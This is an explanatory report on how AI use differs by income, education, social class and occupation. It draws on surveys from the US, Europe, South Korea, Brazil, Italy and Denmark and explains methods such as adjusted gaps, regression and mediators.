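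Evidence from Canada suggests that graduates rate their general skills more highly than equally skilled people without degrees. Das, Leduc and Guha (2026), in *Conditional Endorsement*, analysed an international survey that tests adults in literacy, numeracy and problem solving, then asks them what share of the questions they think they got right. If someone with upper secondary education had a 50% chance of placing themselves above a particular level, a similar person with the same score and a bachelor's degree would have a 62% chance. If the same is true of AI, self-ratings will exaggerate the education gap.

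It may not be true of AI. In research on financial knowledge among older Canadians, which Das and colleagues used as a model, the overconfident people were typically older men with a high-school education or less. Such overconfidence would make a self-rating scale understate the education gap. Many of the weakest participants in the general-skills survey also dropped out before the question about their own performance. Those who dropped out scored about 233 on average, against 274 for those who stayed, so the result is weak evidence about people with the lowest skills.

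Self-ratings can also mislead when comparing men and women. Canadian women gave much lower estimates of their performance than men with the same scores. In Italy, Savoldi and colleagues found that people with AI training rated their own AI literacy higher than people without it, but the difference was smaller for women. Without a test, nobody can tell whether the women learned less from their training or were more modest about what they learned.

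Markus and colleagues gave German-speaking adults both a self-rating scale and a 12-question AI test. Comparing graduates and non-graduates with the same test score in their data would show which group rates itself higher, and by how much.

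## Use in the general population, by income and education

In the main American and European surveys, AI use rises with both income and education. The table gives recent figures and the question used to obtain each one.

| Source | Date | Population | What counts as use | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues (Pew) | February 2026 | US adults | Ever use a chatbot | Lower income 41%, middle income 49%, upper income 66% |
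| USAFacts (Census pulse survey) | June 2025 | US adults, answering for their household | Anyone in the household used AI in the past two months | Under $25,000 40.2%, $150,000 or more 76.7% |
| USAFacts (Census pulse survey) | June 2025 | As above | As above | No high-school diploma 29.6%, diploma 46.1%, some college 55.8%, bachelor's degree 74.9% |
| NORC | November 2025 | US adults | Use AI at least occasionally for personal activities | High school or less 50%, some college 60%, bachelor's degree or more 78% |
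| Watanabe (Eurostat data) | 2025 | People aged 16 to 74 in the EU | Used generative AI in the past three months | Low education 22.3%, medium 25.7%, high 49.0% |

In the European data, low education means having finished lower secondary school at most, medium means having finished upper secondary school, and high means having a higher-education qualification.

The gap between the top and bottom groups ranges from 25 points in the Pew survey to 45 points by education in the Census survey, partly because some surveys define their groups more narrowly than others. Ford and Ford tabulated the Census survey by seven income brackets and found a 37-point gap between the top and bottom brackets, which each contain about a fifth of adults. Merging brackets to compare roughly the poorest third (under $50,000) with the richest third ($100,000 or more) gives rates of 41% and 72% and reduces the gap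 to 30 points.

Question wording may also affect the size of the education gap. NORC asked about "AI" and found a 28-point gap. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI?* asked the same panel about generative AI. Ford and Ford quote its figures as 67% of people with a bachelor's degree or more and 46% of high-school graduates, a gap of 21 points. The two surveys also differ in date and in how they define the lowest education group.

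Bailey (2026) concludes in *Who Benefits From AI?* that AI use in the Census data tracks income and education "almost perfectly". Average use does rise with each step in income and education, but income is a poor predictor of whether a particular household uses AI. Two-fifths of the poorest households contained someone who used it, and almost a quarter of the richest did not.

### Where the gap lies

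In the EU, most of the education gap lies between people with and without higher education. The rate of use rises by 3.4 points from low to medium education, then by 23.3 points from medium to high. *Who uses generative AI?*, a 2026 working paper from Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions, analyses the same data and, according to Watanabe's summary, finds a threshold at higher education.

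Use rises more evenly with education in the United States. In the Census survey, the rate rises by 16.5 percentage points with a high-school diploma, another 9.7 with some college and another 19.1 with a bachelor's degree. The last increase is still the largest, as it is in NORC's figures.

AI use varies little by income among households below $50,000. In Ford and Ford's tabulation, the rate is 39% for households under $25,000, 43% for the next bracket and 45% for households with $35,000 to $49,999. It then rises to 57% for households with $50,000 to $74,999 and 76% in the top bracket. Pew found a similar pattern, with a gap of 8 points between the lower and middle income tiers and 17 between the middle and upper tiers. A programme for households under $25,000 would therefore miss many households just above that line that use AI at almost the same rate.

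### Students in the low-education group

The small difference between low and medium education in the EU is partly an illusion, because the low-education group includes people who are still at school. The effect is strongest in the first four countries in this table, which draws on Watanabe's figures for 2025:

| Country | Everyone | Low education | High education | Gap between high and low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
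| Latvia | 33.4% | 42.4% | 46.9% | 4.5 points |
| Estonia | 46.6% | 47.6% | 54.7% | 7.1 points |
| Czechia | 35.4% | 47.2% | 55.8% | 8.6 points |
| Lithuania | 36.9% | 44.0% | 53.9% | 9.9 points |
| Greece | 44.1% | 18.9% | 66.4% | 47.5 points |
| Malta | 46.5% | 14.9% | 71.5% | 56.6 points |

Estonia and Malta have almost the same overall rate, but the education gap is eight times as large in Malta. Estonia's smaller gap does not show that it has nearly solved the problem. In the first four countries, the low and high education groups are both above the national average, so the medium group must be below it. This means that people who finished only secondary school use AI less than people who haven't finished it, probably because many in the low group are still at school.

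Young people's rates of use support this explanation. Digital Watch's *Young Europeans lead surge in generative AI adoption* gives the share of people aged 16 to 24 using generative AI as 78.5% in Czechia and 83.5% in Greece. If young people with low education use AI at these rates, and older people with low education use it at 10% in both countries, we can calculate what share of the low-education group must be young:

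Czechia: (47.2 − 10) / (78.5 − 10) = 54%

Greece: (18.9 − 10) / (83.5 − 10) = 12%

Young people in Czechia and Greece use AI at similar rates, so the difference comes from how many older people are in the low-education group. Most older Czechs finished upper secondary school, so relatively few are in that group, whereas many older Greeks left school earlier. The 10% is an assumption, but it is consistent with Eurostat's finding that only 7% of people aged 65 to 74 in the EU use generative AI.

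Young people still in education also raise the low-education group's rate in the EU average, though by less. If a fifth of that group were aged 16 to 24 and used AI at the EU rate for that age (64%), the rate for the rest would be about 12%, roughly half the rate for people with medium education. Most undergraduates count as medium education, so that group's rate would also fall without its students. Figures for people aged 25 to 54 would leave out most students and give a better idea of how much finishing secondary school matters.

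This problem is smaller in American surveys of adults because they exclude people under 18. But they still count most undergraduates as having "some college" or only a high-school education, which probably raises the rates of AI use for those groups.

### South Korea, Brazil and Italy

Surveys elsewhere show the same pattern. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports that 63.5% of South Korean workers have used generative AI. Use for work in the survey week was much higher among workers with a four-year degree than among those with a high-school education or less, and it also rose with income.

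Brazilian researchers group people by social class, from A at the top to E at the bottom. Cetic.br's *Usuários de ferramenta de inteligência artificial, por frequência de uso* (2026) covers internet users who use AI tools. In classes A and B, 39% were in the most frequent category of use, compared with 27% in class C and 20% in classes D and E. The share was 16% among AI users who relied on a phone and 33% among those who had both a phone and a computer.

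These figures leave out Brazilians who are offline. Cetic.br's *TIC Domicílios 2025* (2025), a national household survey, counted 28 million of them, including 14 million in classes D and E and 2 million in classes A and B. The class gap in frequent use must therefore be wider across the whole population than among AI users.

In Italy, an online survey by Savoldi and colleagues found that 85% of graduates and 71% of non-graduates had used a chatbot in the previous twelve months. The rates were 78% in the lower socioeconomic group and 86% in the higher one. These figures are far too high for Italy as a whole, since Eurostat found that only 20% of people there had used generative AI in the previous three months. The longer recall period cannot explain a fourfold difference, so most of it probably comes from the survey's reliance on online volunteers. If the non-graduates who volunteered were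 unusually keen on AI, the survey may also understate the education gap.

### How often people use AI, and which service

Gaps in frequent use seem to be larger than gaps in any use. Bailey cites a poll of American and British workers by the *Financial Times* and Focaldata, in which more than 60% of high earners used AI daily, compared with 16% of lower earners. High earners were almost four times as likely to use AI daily, whereas people in Pew's upper-income tier were 1.6 times as likely as those in its lower-income tier to use chatbots at all.

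The two surveys are too different to compare exactly. If only 66% of the high earners used AI, as in Pew's upper tier, nine in ten of those users would have to use it every day to match the poll. The workers in the poll probably used AI more than the general population does. But the Brazilian figures also show more frequent use at the top among AI users, so this poll isn't the only evidence for the pattern.

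Weekly use is easier to compare across the American population. Epoch AI combined three surveys by Ipsos from March and April 2026 and calculated the household incomes of each service's weekly users. Of ChatGPT's users, 60.3% had household incomes of $100,000 or more, but so did half of all adults. To find how much more likely richer people are to use a service, we need to divide each group's share of users by its share of the population:

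ChatGPT, $100,000 or more: 60.3 / 50 = 1.21

ChatGPT, under $50,000: 17.2 / 24 = 0.72

Ratio: 1.21 / 0.72 = 1.7

The same calculation for the other main services gives:

| Service | Share of users with $100,000 or more | Share of users with under $50,000 | How many times as likely the richer group is to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 79.8% | 6.4% | 6.0 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 63.7% | 14.6% | 2.1 |
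| ChatGPT | 60.3% | 17.2% | 1.7 |
| Google Gemini | 55.9% | 19.6% | 1.4 |
| Grok | 56.2% | 21.6% | 1.2 |
| Meta AI | 36.5% | 32.1% | 0.5 |

People in the lower-income group are about twice as likely as people in the higher-income group to use Meta AI, which is built into free messaging and social media apps. For Claude, the higher-income group could be anywhere from about 4 to 11 times as likely to be users, a wide range because the sample has only 201 Claude users. Epoch AI took the population shares of the income groups from a Census Bureau survey rather than from the Ipsos panel, so if the panel overrepresents higher-income people, all the ratios of higher-income to lower-income use are too high by the same factor. Their order would not change.

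The Decoder's *Survey finds Claude's weekly active users in the US skew far wealthier* reports that among people with household incomes of $100,000 or more, 6% used Claude in a given week, 37% used ChatGPT and 44% used no AI service. So 56% of this group used AI. Since this group is half the population and about half of all adults used AI, the rate for everyone else must be around 44%. This 12-point gap is much smaller than Pew's 25-point gap because it compares two halves of the population instead of the top and bottom tiers.

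### Raw and adjusted gaps

The gaps so far are raw gaps, which compare groups as they are. An adjusted gap compares people who are alike in some other way, such as age. The following example shows how much that can change the answer:

| | Young people who use AI | Older people who use AI | Share of the group who are young |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 70% | 35% | 60% |
| Others | 60% | 20% | 40% |

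The raw rates are:

Graduates: 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 35% = 56%

Others: 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 20% = 36%

The raw gap is 20 points. Some of it exists only because graduates are younger. To remove that part, we calculate what the rates would be if half of each group were young:

Graduates: 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 35% = 52.5%

Others: 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%

The adjusted gap is 12.5 points, so the difference in age accounts for the other 7.5. The adjusted gap depends on the half-and-half age mix, because the education gap is 10 points among young people and 15 among older people. If only 30% of each group were young, the adjusted gap would be 13.5 points. Two studies can therefore get different adjusted gaps from the same rates of use if they apply those rates to populations with different age mixes.

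Adjusting for age would probably widen the 8.6-point gap between education groups in Czechia, because young students raise the low-education group's rate of AI use.

Age probably explains less of the income gap, since young adults and pensioners both often have low incomes. In Pew's survey, chatbot use is 66% among people under 30, 61% at ages 30 to 49, 42% at ages 50 to 64 and 23% at 65 and over. In a hypothetical example, lower-income adults are split 25%, 25%, 20% and 30% across these four age groups, and upper-income adults 12%, 40%, 30% and 18%. If income made no difference at any age, 47% of lower-income adults and 49% of upper-income adults would use chatbots. Age would then account for only 2 points of the 25-point income gap.

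### What regressions find

Researchers usually want to adjust for several characteristics at once. They use regression, which estimates how much each characteristic is associated with AI use when the others stay the same. Ford and Ford applied a common version, logistic regression, to 7,209 respondents in the June 2025 Census survey:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the chance that the respondent's household uses AI, and each x is 1 if the respondent belongs to a particular group, such as people with a graduate degree, and 0 otherwise. The b for each group is hard to interpret directly, so Ford and Ford converted the results to percentage points. In effect, they predicted everyone's chance of use twice, for example once as if they all had a graduate degree and once as if none had been to college, and averaged the difference.

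Their model included income, education, age, sex, race, working from home and living in a metropolitan area. The raw gaps below come from their table of rates:

| Group | Compared with | Raw gap | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income $50,000 to $74,999 | Under $25,000 | 18 points | 15 points |
| Income $100,000 to $149,999 | Under $25,000 | 27 points | 16 points |
| Income $150,000 or more | Under $25,000 | 37 points | 21 points |
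| Some college | No college | 14 points | 8 points |
| Bachelor's degree | No college | 29 points | 15 points |
| Graduate degree | No college | 38 points | 26 points |

More than half of the gap between the top and bottom income groups remains, as does about two-thirds of the gap between people with a graduate degree and people who never went to college. Neither result is likely to be due to chance, since the standard errors imply 95% confidence intervals of about 13 to 29 points for the top income group and 20 to 31 points for graduate degrees. The two income brackets between $25,000 and $50,000 were not clearly different from the lowest one.

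The results for education support Ford and Ford's conclusion that the AI divide is "a human capital problem", but their claim that it is "not an access problem" goes too far. Among people with the same education, the richest were still 21 points more likely than the poorest to report AI use, a larger difference than a bachelor's degree makes. The regression can't show whether this gap comes from money, jobs or having friends and colleagues who use AI.

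Household size may also contribute, because the survey question covered anyone in the household and the model does not adjust for the number of adults.

Savoldi and colleagues also found that less-educated Italians were less likely to have adopted chatbots. Watanabe cites a nationwide survey by Suárez and García-Mariñoso that found the same association with education in a logistic regression.

### Whether to adjust for occupation

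Adjusting for age removes a distortion because a degree doesn't change a person's age. But a degree often leads to an office job, which gives people reasons to use AI. This makes occupation a mediator, a variable on the path between a cause and its effect, and adjusting for it removes part of education's effect on AI use.

In this example, most of the education gap runs through jobs:

| | Office workers who use AI | Other workers who use AI | Share in office jobs | All workers who use AI |
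|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 60% | 30% | 70% | 51% |
| Others | 55% | 25% | 30% | 34% |

The raw gap in AI use between graduates and non-graduates is 17 points, but among people in the same kind of job it is 5. A study that adjusted for occupation could report that education hardly matters, even though graduates are much more likely to use AI. The other 12 points come from differences in the jobs that graduates and non-graduates hold, and those differences are a large part of what people usually mean by inequality.

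The case for adjusting for occupation is that people in different jobs have different needs. A roofer who doesn't use a chatbot at work is not obviously worse off for it. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* suggests that the income gap in South Korea reflects the number of high earners in white-collar jobs, where AI is most useful. It found higher use in occupations where AI can do more of the tasks, but that alone does not show how much of the income gap would remain among people in the same job.

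Differences in how much people need AI at work explain less about their use of it outside work. A roofer has as much reason as an accountant to ask a chatbot about a tax form, and NORC's 28-point education gap covers only personal activities. Jobs may still contribute indirectly, because people who learn to use a chatbot at work can also use it at home.

Ford and Ford's model doesn't include occupation, but it partly accounts for it by adjusting for working from home, which is much more common in office jobs. Their 26-point gap for graduate degrees therefore excludes some of the advantage that a degree brings through work, but it doesn't compare people in the same job.

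The right adjustment depends on the question:

| Question | What to hold constant |
|---|---|
| How unequal is AI use today? | Nothing |
| Do less-educated people use AI less only because they are older? | Age |
| Do less-educated people use AI less even in the same kind of job? | Age and occupation |
| Would more money raise AI use among people with the same education and job? | Age, education and occupation, ideally in an experiment that gives some people the money |

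Comparing retired people can help separate the effect of education from that of current work, because they have no employer to supply AI or train them to use it. If the gap in AI use between education groups were as wide among retired people as among workers of similar ages, current jobs could not be the main cause. Researchers would also need to ask what people did before they retired, since a former secretary spent decades at a keyboard and a former warehouse worker probably did not.

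## Use at work

Work may be the largest source of the income gap in AI use, because a person's job affects both their pay and how likely they are to use AI. Jobs differ in how many of their tasks suit a chatbot and in how much autonomy they allow. A consultant can try a new tool without asking anyone, but a call-centre agent may have to follow a script on a computer that blocks other software. Some employers buy AI tools and urge their staff to use them, while others forbid them.

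### Pay, education and occupation

About half of American workers use AI in their jobs. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that, as of August 2026, 53% of employees use it at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily. In the RPS, 45% of workers aged 18 to 64 used generative AI for their jobs in the second quarter of 2026 (Bick, Blandin and Deming, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*). The RPS figure is lower, probably because its question, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", does not prompt people to count use a few times a year.

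The sharpest contrast by pay and education comes from a June 2026 Ipsos survey of 1,533 adults in the workforce, sponsored by the Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive economic policy group in Washington. Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026) reports that half of workers without a degree who earn less than $50,000 never use AI at work, whereas 80% of college graduates use it at least occasionally. This gap of about 30 points can't be attributed to income or education alone, because the first group is defined by both and the second only by education. By type of job, 54% of white-collar workers and 21% of blue-collar workers use AI at work at least monthly.

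Education gaps in AI use at work are similar in other rich countries. For *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed workers in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Italy, Sweden and the Netherlands in 2025 and again in early 2026. On average, the share using generative AI for their jobs was 25 percentage points higher among university graduates than among other workers.

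Daily use varies widely by industry. Gallup found that 44% of employees in technology use AI every day, compared with 29% in finance, 24% in professional services and between 8% and 17% in the other seven industries it tracks.

The American Job Quality Study, by Gallup, Jobs for the Future and The Families & Workers Fund, covered aspects of job quality beyond pay and published results on AI in October 2026. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that 28% of employees used AI at least weekly, while 54% had not used it at work. *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026) reports that AI users are more likely than other employees to already hold quality jobs. Good jobs may give people more reason and freedom to use AI, or people who get good jobs may also tend to try new tools. Comparing users with non-users can't distinguish between these explanations.

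### Asking workers about their tasks

Bick and colleagues added questions about tasks to the RPS because people in the same industry or pay bracket do different jobs, and each job involves many tasks. They pooled four rounds, from August 2025 to May 2026, with about 14,000 employed respondents.

The method has three steps. First, respondents type in their job title and choose from suggested occupations. If none of the suggestions fits, a matching program proposes five more based on the job title and industry. Second, the survey shows them the ten most important tasks for that occupation, according to ONET, a US government database of what each occupation involves. They tick the tasks they actually do, 4.7 on average. Third, those who use generative AI at work tick the tasks it regularly helps them with. The rate of AI use for a task is then:

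workers who use AI for the task / workers who do the task

The measure is useful because it divides by the number of people who do the task. If 2% of all workers use AI to prepare research reports, that could mean few people prepare such reports or few of those who do use AI. The actual rate among people who prepare them is 61%.

Rates are also high for reading technical documents and analysing data, but zero for driving trucks to work sites and collecting samples from patients. The ranking of tasks was fairly stable between rounds, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.76, so the answers are not just noise. The method misses AI use in tasks outside an occupation's top ten.

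In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers use generative AI, but use exceeds 70% in only one occupation in six and for no single task. Occupations with very high rates, such as software developers (79%), combine several tasks for which AI use is moderately common, so most people in the job use it for at least one of them.

### Jobs that could use AI but don't

Before surveys like this existed, economists predicted which jobs AI would affect by calculating "exposure" scores. One well-known score is the share of an occupation's tasks in which a language model could at least double a worker's productivity. Comparing such scores with surveyed use tests how far workers' tasks determine who uses AI.

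In the RPS analysis, one score that predates generative AI explains less than 1% of the variation in AI use between occupations, and the others explain between 5% and 53%. In the well-known set of scores, the version that assumes the least capable AI explains 5% and the version that assumes the most capable AI explains 50%.

The errors in the predictions are informative about inequality. This table compares actual use with the rate that the exposure score with the most capable AI would predict:

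| Occupation | Predicted use | Actual use |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | 52% | 80% |
| Information security analysts | 57% | 85% |
| Special education teachers | 39% | 71% |
| Customer service representatives | 61% | 30% |
| Bank tellers | 52% | 18% |
| Medical secretaries | 61% | 17% |
| Receptionists | 54% | 8% |

Most of the occupations that use AI less than predicted are clerical. Many of these jobs are poorly paid, so part of the income gap in AI use at work seems to come from people whose tasks would suit AI but who don't use it.

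Bick and colleagues explain this with a simple model, in which a worker uses AI for a task if:

gain in productivity > barrier for the task + barrier for the worker + barrier for that worker in that task

A medical secretary may save as much time as a marketing manager by drafting letters with AI, but her letters contain patients' records, which raises the barrier for the task. Her own barrier may also be higher if she has had little practice with software or gets no reward for finishing early. Chief executives and security analysts have more freedom in how they work. The survey did not measure autonomy or confidentiality rules, so these explanations are only plausible interpretations of the pattern.

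Some of the surprises may also be due to chance. Among construction equipment operators, 61% appear to use AI, three times the predicted share. But the analysis includes occupations with as few as 20 respondents, and in a sample that small the margin of error for 61% is about 21 percentage points. The largest prediction errors will tend to come from occupations with small samples. The clerical result is more convincing because AI use in several similar occupations differs from the prediction in the same direction.

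### Between jobs and within them

People in the same job differ widely in whether they use AI. A worker's detailed occupation explains only 18% of the variation in who uses it at work. Jobs could still account for a larger share of the gap in AI use between income groups.

Consider two groups of equal size, in which 60% of higher-paid workers and 30% of lower-paid workers use AI. Overall, 45% do. The share of the variation between individuals that the pay group explains is:

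0.15² / (0.45 × 0.55) = 9%

Here 0.15 is each group's distance from the average. So even a 30-point gap explains only 9% of the variation in who uses AI, because both groups include many users and non-users. Occupation explains twice as much, so differences between occupations could, in principle, produce the entire gap. Whether they do depends on how closely pay follows an occupation's rate of AI use. The extremes suggest a fairly close link, with chief executives, financial advisers and software developers near the top and cleaners and fast-food workers near the bottom, where 11% to 14% use AI.

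There is less direct evidence on gaps within jobs. Bick and colleagues examined AI use for each combination of worker and task. The task alone explained 11.2% of the variation in use, and adding the worker's education, age, sex and race raised this only to 12.7%. When they instead accounted for each worker's individual tendency to use AI, the figure rose to 44%. Some people use AI for much of their work while others in similar work don't use it at all, and demographic characteristics explain little of the difference.

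There could still be a meaningful education gap even though demographics contribute little. The published distribution suggests that workers use AI in roughly a fifth of the tasks they do. If education accounted for the whole 1.5-point increase, the arithmetic above would allow a gap of about 10 points between two groups of equal size, such as 25% and 15%.

The evidence therefore suggests that differences between jobs produce most of the gap in AI use at work, though a smaller gap may remain among people doing the same tasks. Researchers could test this directly with the RPS, which records both earnings and occupation. They could compare the gap in AI use between higher and lower earners before and after adjusting for detailed occupation.

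### From work to home

Using AI at work also seems to lead people to use it elsewhere, so people's jobs would affect their use of AI outside work too. In the RPS, workers who use AI in their jobs are 37 percentage points more likely to use it outside work than similar workers who don't. Some of that difference must be because people who like new technology use it in both places.

To reduce this problem, Bick and colleagues predicted whether each worker would use AI at work from how often other people use it for the tasks in that worker's job. The prediction therefore reflects the job rather than the worker's own choices. Using this prediction, they estimate that using AI at work raises the chance of using it outside work by 50 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 25 to 76.

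If jobs were to create a 30-point gap in use at work, this estimate implies a gap in use outside work of:

30 × 0.50 = 15 points

The interval runs from about 8 to 23 points. A gap of that size would make work a major reason why even private use of AI differs by income among employed people.

The estimate assumes that, within a broad group of occupations, people who are keen on AI are no more likely than others to end up in jobs whose tasks suit it. That is doubtful, because a person who enjoys computers is more likely to become a data analyst than an office manager, and would probably have used a chatbot at home in either job. The true effect could therefore be smaller than 50 points.

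Experience may also widen differences in use. Among workers who use AI for at least one task, those who were already using it six months earlier use it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users in the same occupation. Practice may explain this gap, or the people who started first may have been the most enthusiastic.

### The Danish study

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 18,000 Danish workers in 2023 and 2024, when ChatGPT was little more than a year old. Their paper, *The Unequal Adoption of ChatGPT Exacerbates Existing Inequalities among Workers* (PNAS, 2025), dealt with the order of events better than most later surveys. Its rates of use are now out of date, but its design and its findings on obstacles are still useful.

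The survey covered eleven occupations in which ChatGPT could plausibly help, including accounting, journalism, teaching and software development. The researchers linked each person's answers to official Danish records of earnings and employment. This avoided two weaknesses of ordinary surveys, which rely on people remembering their pay correctly and record only their current earnings.

In the records, ChatGPT users had earned slightly more than non-users before ChatGPT existed, so the tool can't have caused the difference. Users also tended to have less work experience, which normally goes with lower pay, so the difference is more notable than its size suggests. Because all eleven occupations were suited to AI, the study leaves out the much larger contrast between office workers and, say, cleaners. Even among workers with good reason to use ChatGPT, the better-paid were more likely to do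 so.

Many of the workers thought ChatGPT could save them a lot of time but did not use it. Two common obstacles were employer restrictions and a feeling that they needed training first.

Humlum and Vestergaard also ran an experiment to test whether workers held back from using ChatGPT because they underestimated its benefits. They gave a randomly chosen group experts' estimates of how much time ChatGPT could save in their own job tasks. The information changed their beliefs about the tool but had little effect on whether they later used it. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a comparison of informed and uninformed workers. Information might still help people who know much less about AI than Danish journalists and accountants did.

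Lindenlaub and colleagues, whose work Bick and colleagues cite, linked a 2024 survey of German workers to administrative records and also found that exposure scores predict AI use only moderately well. The gender gap seems to have been larger in the Danish study than in the seven-country surveys of 2025 and 2026, where men's use exceeded women's by an average of 4 points. The seven-country results cast doubt on the importance of training.

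### Encouragement and tools from employers

In their early 2026 survey, Bick and colleagues asked employees in the seven countries whether their employer encourages them to use AI, provides an AI tool or offers AI training. Among workers whose employer provides neither tools nor training, those who get encouragement are almost five times as likely to use AI:

| What the employer does | Share of workers using AI |
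|---|---|
| None of the three | 10% |
| Provides a tool only | 21% |
| Encourages use only | 47% |

Encouragement remained the strongest predictor after the researchers adjusted for age, education, sex, occupation, industry, firm size and country. Training made no difference once they accounted for encouragement and tools. Perhaps the Danish workers who asked for training mainly needed permission and time to experiment, or perhaps the training that firms now offer isn't very good.

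Encouragement to use AI also predicts use far better than an employee's type of job or workplace does. In each country, age, education and sex explain 9% to 14% of the variation in AI use among employees. Adding occupation, industry and firm size raises this to between 16% and 19%, and adding encouragement raises it to between 42% and 47%.

In early 2026, 43% of workers in the United States used generative AI for their jobs, while the share in the six European countries ranged from 26% in Italy to 36% in the United Kingdom. Over both survey rounds, the average gap among employees was 10.9 percentage points. The researchers estimated that it would be 6.1 points, or 55%, smaller if European workers had the same mix of ages, education, occupations, industries and firm sizes as Americans. Differences in jobs and firms explained more of the gap than demographics did. The St. Louis Fed's *Why Does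 AI Adoption Differ So Much across Countries?* (2026) notes that all these differences together explain the whole gap in Sweden but leave much of it unexplained in Germany, France and Italy.

With employer encouragement added, the analysis accounts for more than 95% of the gap in five of the six countries. In the United States, 42% of employees get both encouragement and tools, compared with 17% in France and 16% in Italy.

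"Account for" has a statistical meaning here, and the researchers stress that their evidence is correlational. Two problems would make employer encouragement appear to have more effect than it does. First, employers have most reason to encourage AI where it is most useful, and even a detailed list of occupations does not capture every difference between jobs. Second, the same employees reported both their own AI use and their employer's attitude, and people who use a chatbot every day are more likely to remember a manager's email about it.

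Gallup goes further and calls manager support "the strongest driver" of adoption. In organisations that have adopted AI, employees who strongly agree that their manager supports its use are 1.7 times as likely as others to use it at least a few times a week. That is also a correlation, and Gallup sells advice to employers on managing staff.

For the income gap, what matters is who gets the encouragement. Suppose that 60% of higher-paid workers and 30% of lower-paid workers have employers who encourage AI use, and that the whole 37-point difference between encouraged and other workers is causal. Encouragement would then produce a gap of:

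(0.60 − 0.30) × 37 = 11 points

If half of the 37 points came from the problems above, the figure would be between 5 and 6. The 60% and 30% are invented, because the seven-country results don't break encouragement down by pay. Employers may matter for inequality, since 53% of Americans in workplaces with more than 250 employees use AI, compared with 26% in those with fewer than 10, though the jobs in large workplaces also differ from those in small ones.

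Workers' expectations could reinforce the difference, because those who think their employer is testing AI to replace them have little reason to help with the test. In the Groundwork Collaborative survey, 46% of workers with a degree thought AI would help them and improve their jobs, compared with 19% of those with a high-school education. Among workers earning less than $50,000, more than a fifth expected AI to make their jobs worse and another 10% expected it to replace them.

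## What people use AI for, and how skilfully

Two people counted as chatbot users in a survey may get very different things from the tool. A site manager might use it to look for gaps in a contract and rehearse a difficult meeting, while her brother uses it to settle arguments about football. Such differences make up the second-level divide, the inequality among people who already have access.

Daepp and Slaughter cite studies of the early internet in which more educated users were more likely to use email, read news and look things up, while less educated users were more likely to spend time on social media. Researchers call uses that tend to improve someone's job, income or knowledge "capital-enhancing". The term describes what an activity usually leads to, so it may not fit a particular case. For example, an idle question about a mole may send someone to a doctor in time, and a job application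 written with a chatbot may be too bland to get a reply.

### Purposes and training in Italy

Savoldi and colleagues surveyed 1,906 Italian-speaking adults in the summer of 2025. They asked the 1,533 who used chatbots how often they did so for each of six purposes, on a scale from 0 (never) to 3 (weekly). Learning had the highest average, 2.1, just ahead of finding information. Leisure, which meant asking questions for fun or company, averaged 0.74. The other purposes were solving problems, creating content and looking for ideas.

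The researchers measured competence in three ways. Respondents rated their agreement with six statements about their own AI literacy, such as "I can recognize errors in language technologies". They said which of five older language tools, including machine translation and voice assistants, they had used. They also said whether they had received any training in AI language tools, and 837 had.

A separate regression for each purpose adjusted for age, gender, education, socioeconomic status and region. Gender was the most consistent predictor, with women using chatbots less often than men for five of the six purposes. Training was the most consistent predictor among the three measures of competence. People with training used chatbots more often for learning, creating content and getting ideas, but not clearly more often for finding information. People with higher self-rated literacy used them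 more often only for solving problems and creating content. None of the three measures predicted leisure use.

Savoldi and colleagues see a divide between purposeful uses of AI, which are associated with competence, and passive or recreational ones. They call this division exploratory, and its categories are indeed rough. Asking for five Christmas gift ideas counts as purposeful and asking for facts counts as passive, although someone who asks which benefits they can claim may gain a lot of money from the answer.

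Graduates used chatbots for work or study in 60% of their chatbot activities, compared with 44% for non-graduates. The difference does not necessarily reflect skill, because a plasterer who is good at using chatbots still has fewer work tasks to give one than a solicitor does. In the regressions, social background was not consistently related to how often people used chatbots for each purpose.

The survey is least reliable on education, because 69% of respondents were graduates, compared with about 15% of Italians. The researchers checked their results by weighting for age, gender and region, but not for education, so they could have missed different patterns among people without degrees.

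### Whether training changes how people use AI

Savoldi and colleagues describe digital literacy as a way to change how people use AI, but a survey at one point in time can't show that training causes purposeful use. It's especially plausible that purposeful use leads people to seek training, because their definition of training includes teaching oneself from online tutorials. Someone who already writes reports with a chatbot has good reason to watch a video about doing it better. Employers may also choose whom to train based on how much writing or analysis each job involves.

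If trained people were simply keener on chatbots in general, we would expect them to use chatbots more for every purpose, but they don't use them more for fun or for looking up facts. Enthusiasm for particular purposes could still explain the pattern, since few people take a course to learn to use a chatbot for company.

Training did not independently predict whether employees used AI in the seven-country surveys, but it might still change what existing users do with it.

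A randomised trial could settle the matter. Researchers would offer a free course to a random half of the people who applied for it, then compare what the two halves asked chatbots over the next six months. The comparison would have to include everyone offered a place, even those who never attended, because those who attend are likely to be the keenest.

### Prompts and social class

Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy found in *The AI Gap* (2025) that people from different social classes also write to chatbots differently. They surveyed 1,000 people, nearly all in the United Kingdom or the United States, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Respondents placed themselves on a ten-rung ladder of social standing. The researchers counted rungs 1 to 3 as lower class, 4 to 7 as middle class and 8 to 10 as upper class. Most early respondents chose the middle, so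 the researchers recruited another 380 people from the two ends.

Middle- and upper-class respondents used chatbots more for work, study, writing, coding and data analysis, while lower-class respondents used them more for entertainment, brainstorming, general conversation and general-knowledge questions. Upper-class respondents also used chatbots more often.

Bassignana and colleagues describe these associations as strong because chance is very unlikely to explain them, but a small difference can also be statistically clear. A common measure of strength is Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect one). For three classes it is:

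V = √(χ² / (N × 2))

Here χ² is the result of the researchers' test and N is the number of answers. Their figures give a V of 0.18 for how often people use chatbots and about 0.1 for both the setting and the task. Class therefore only weakly predicts what any one person does with a chatbot.

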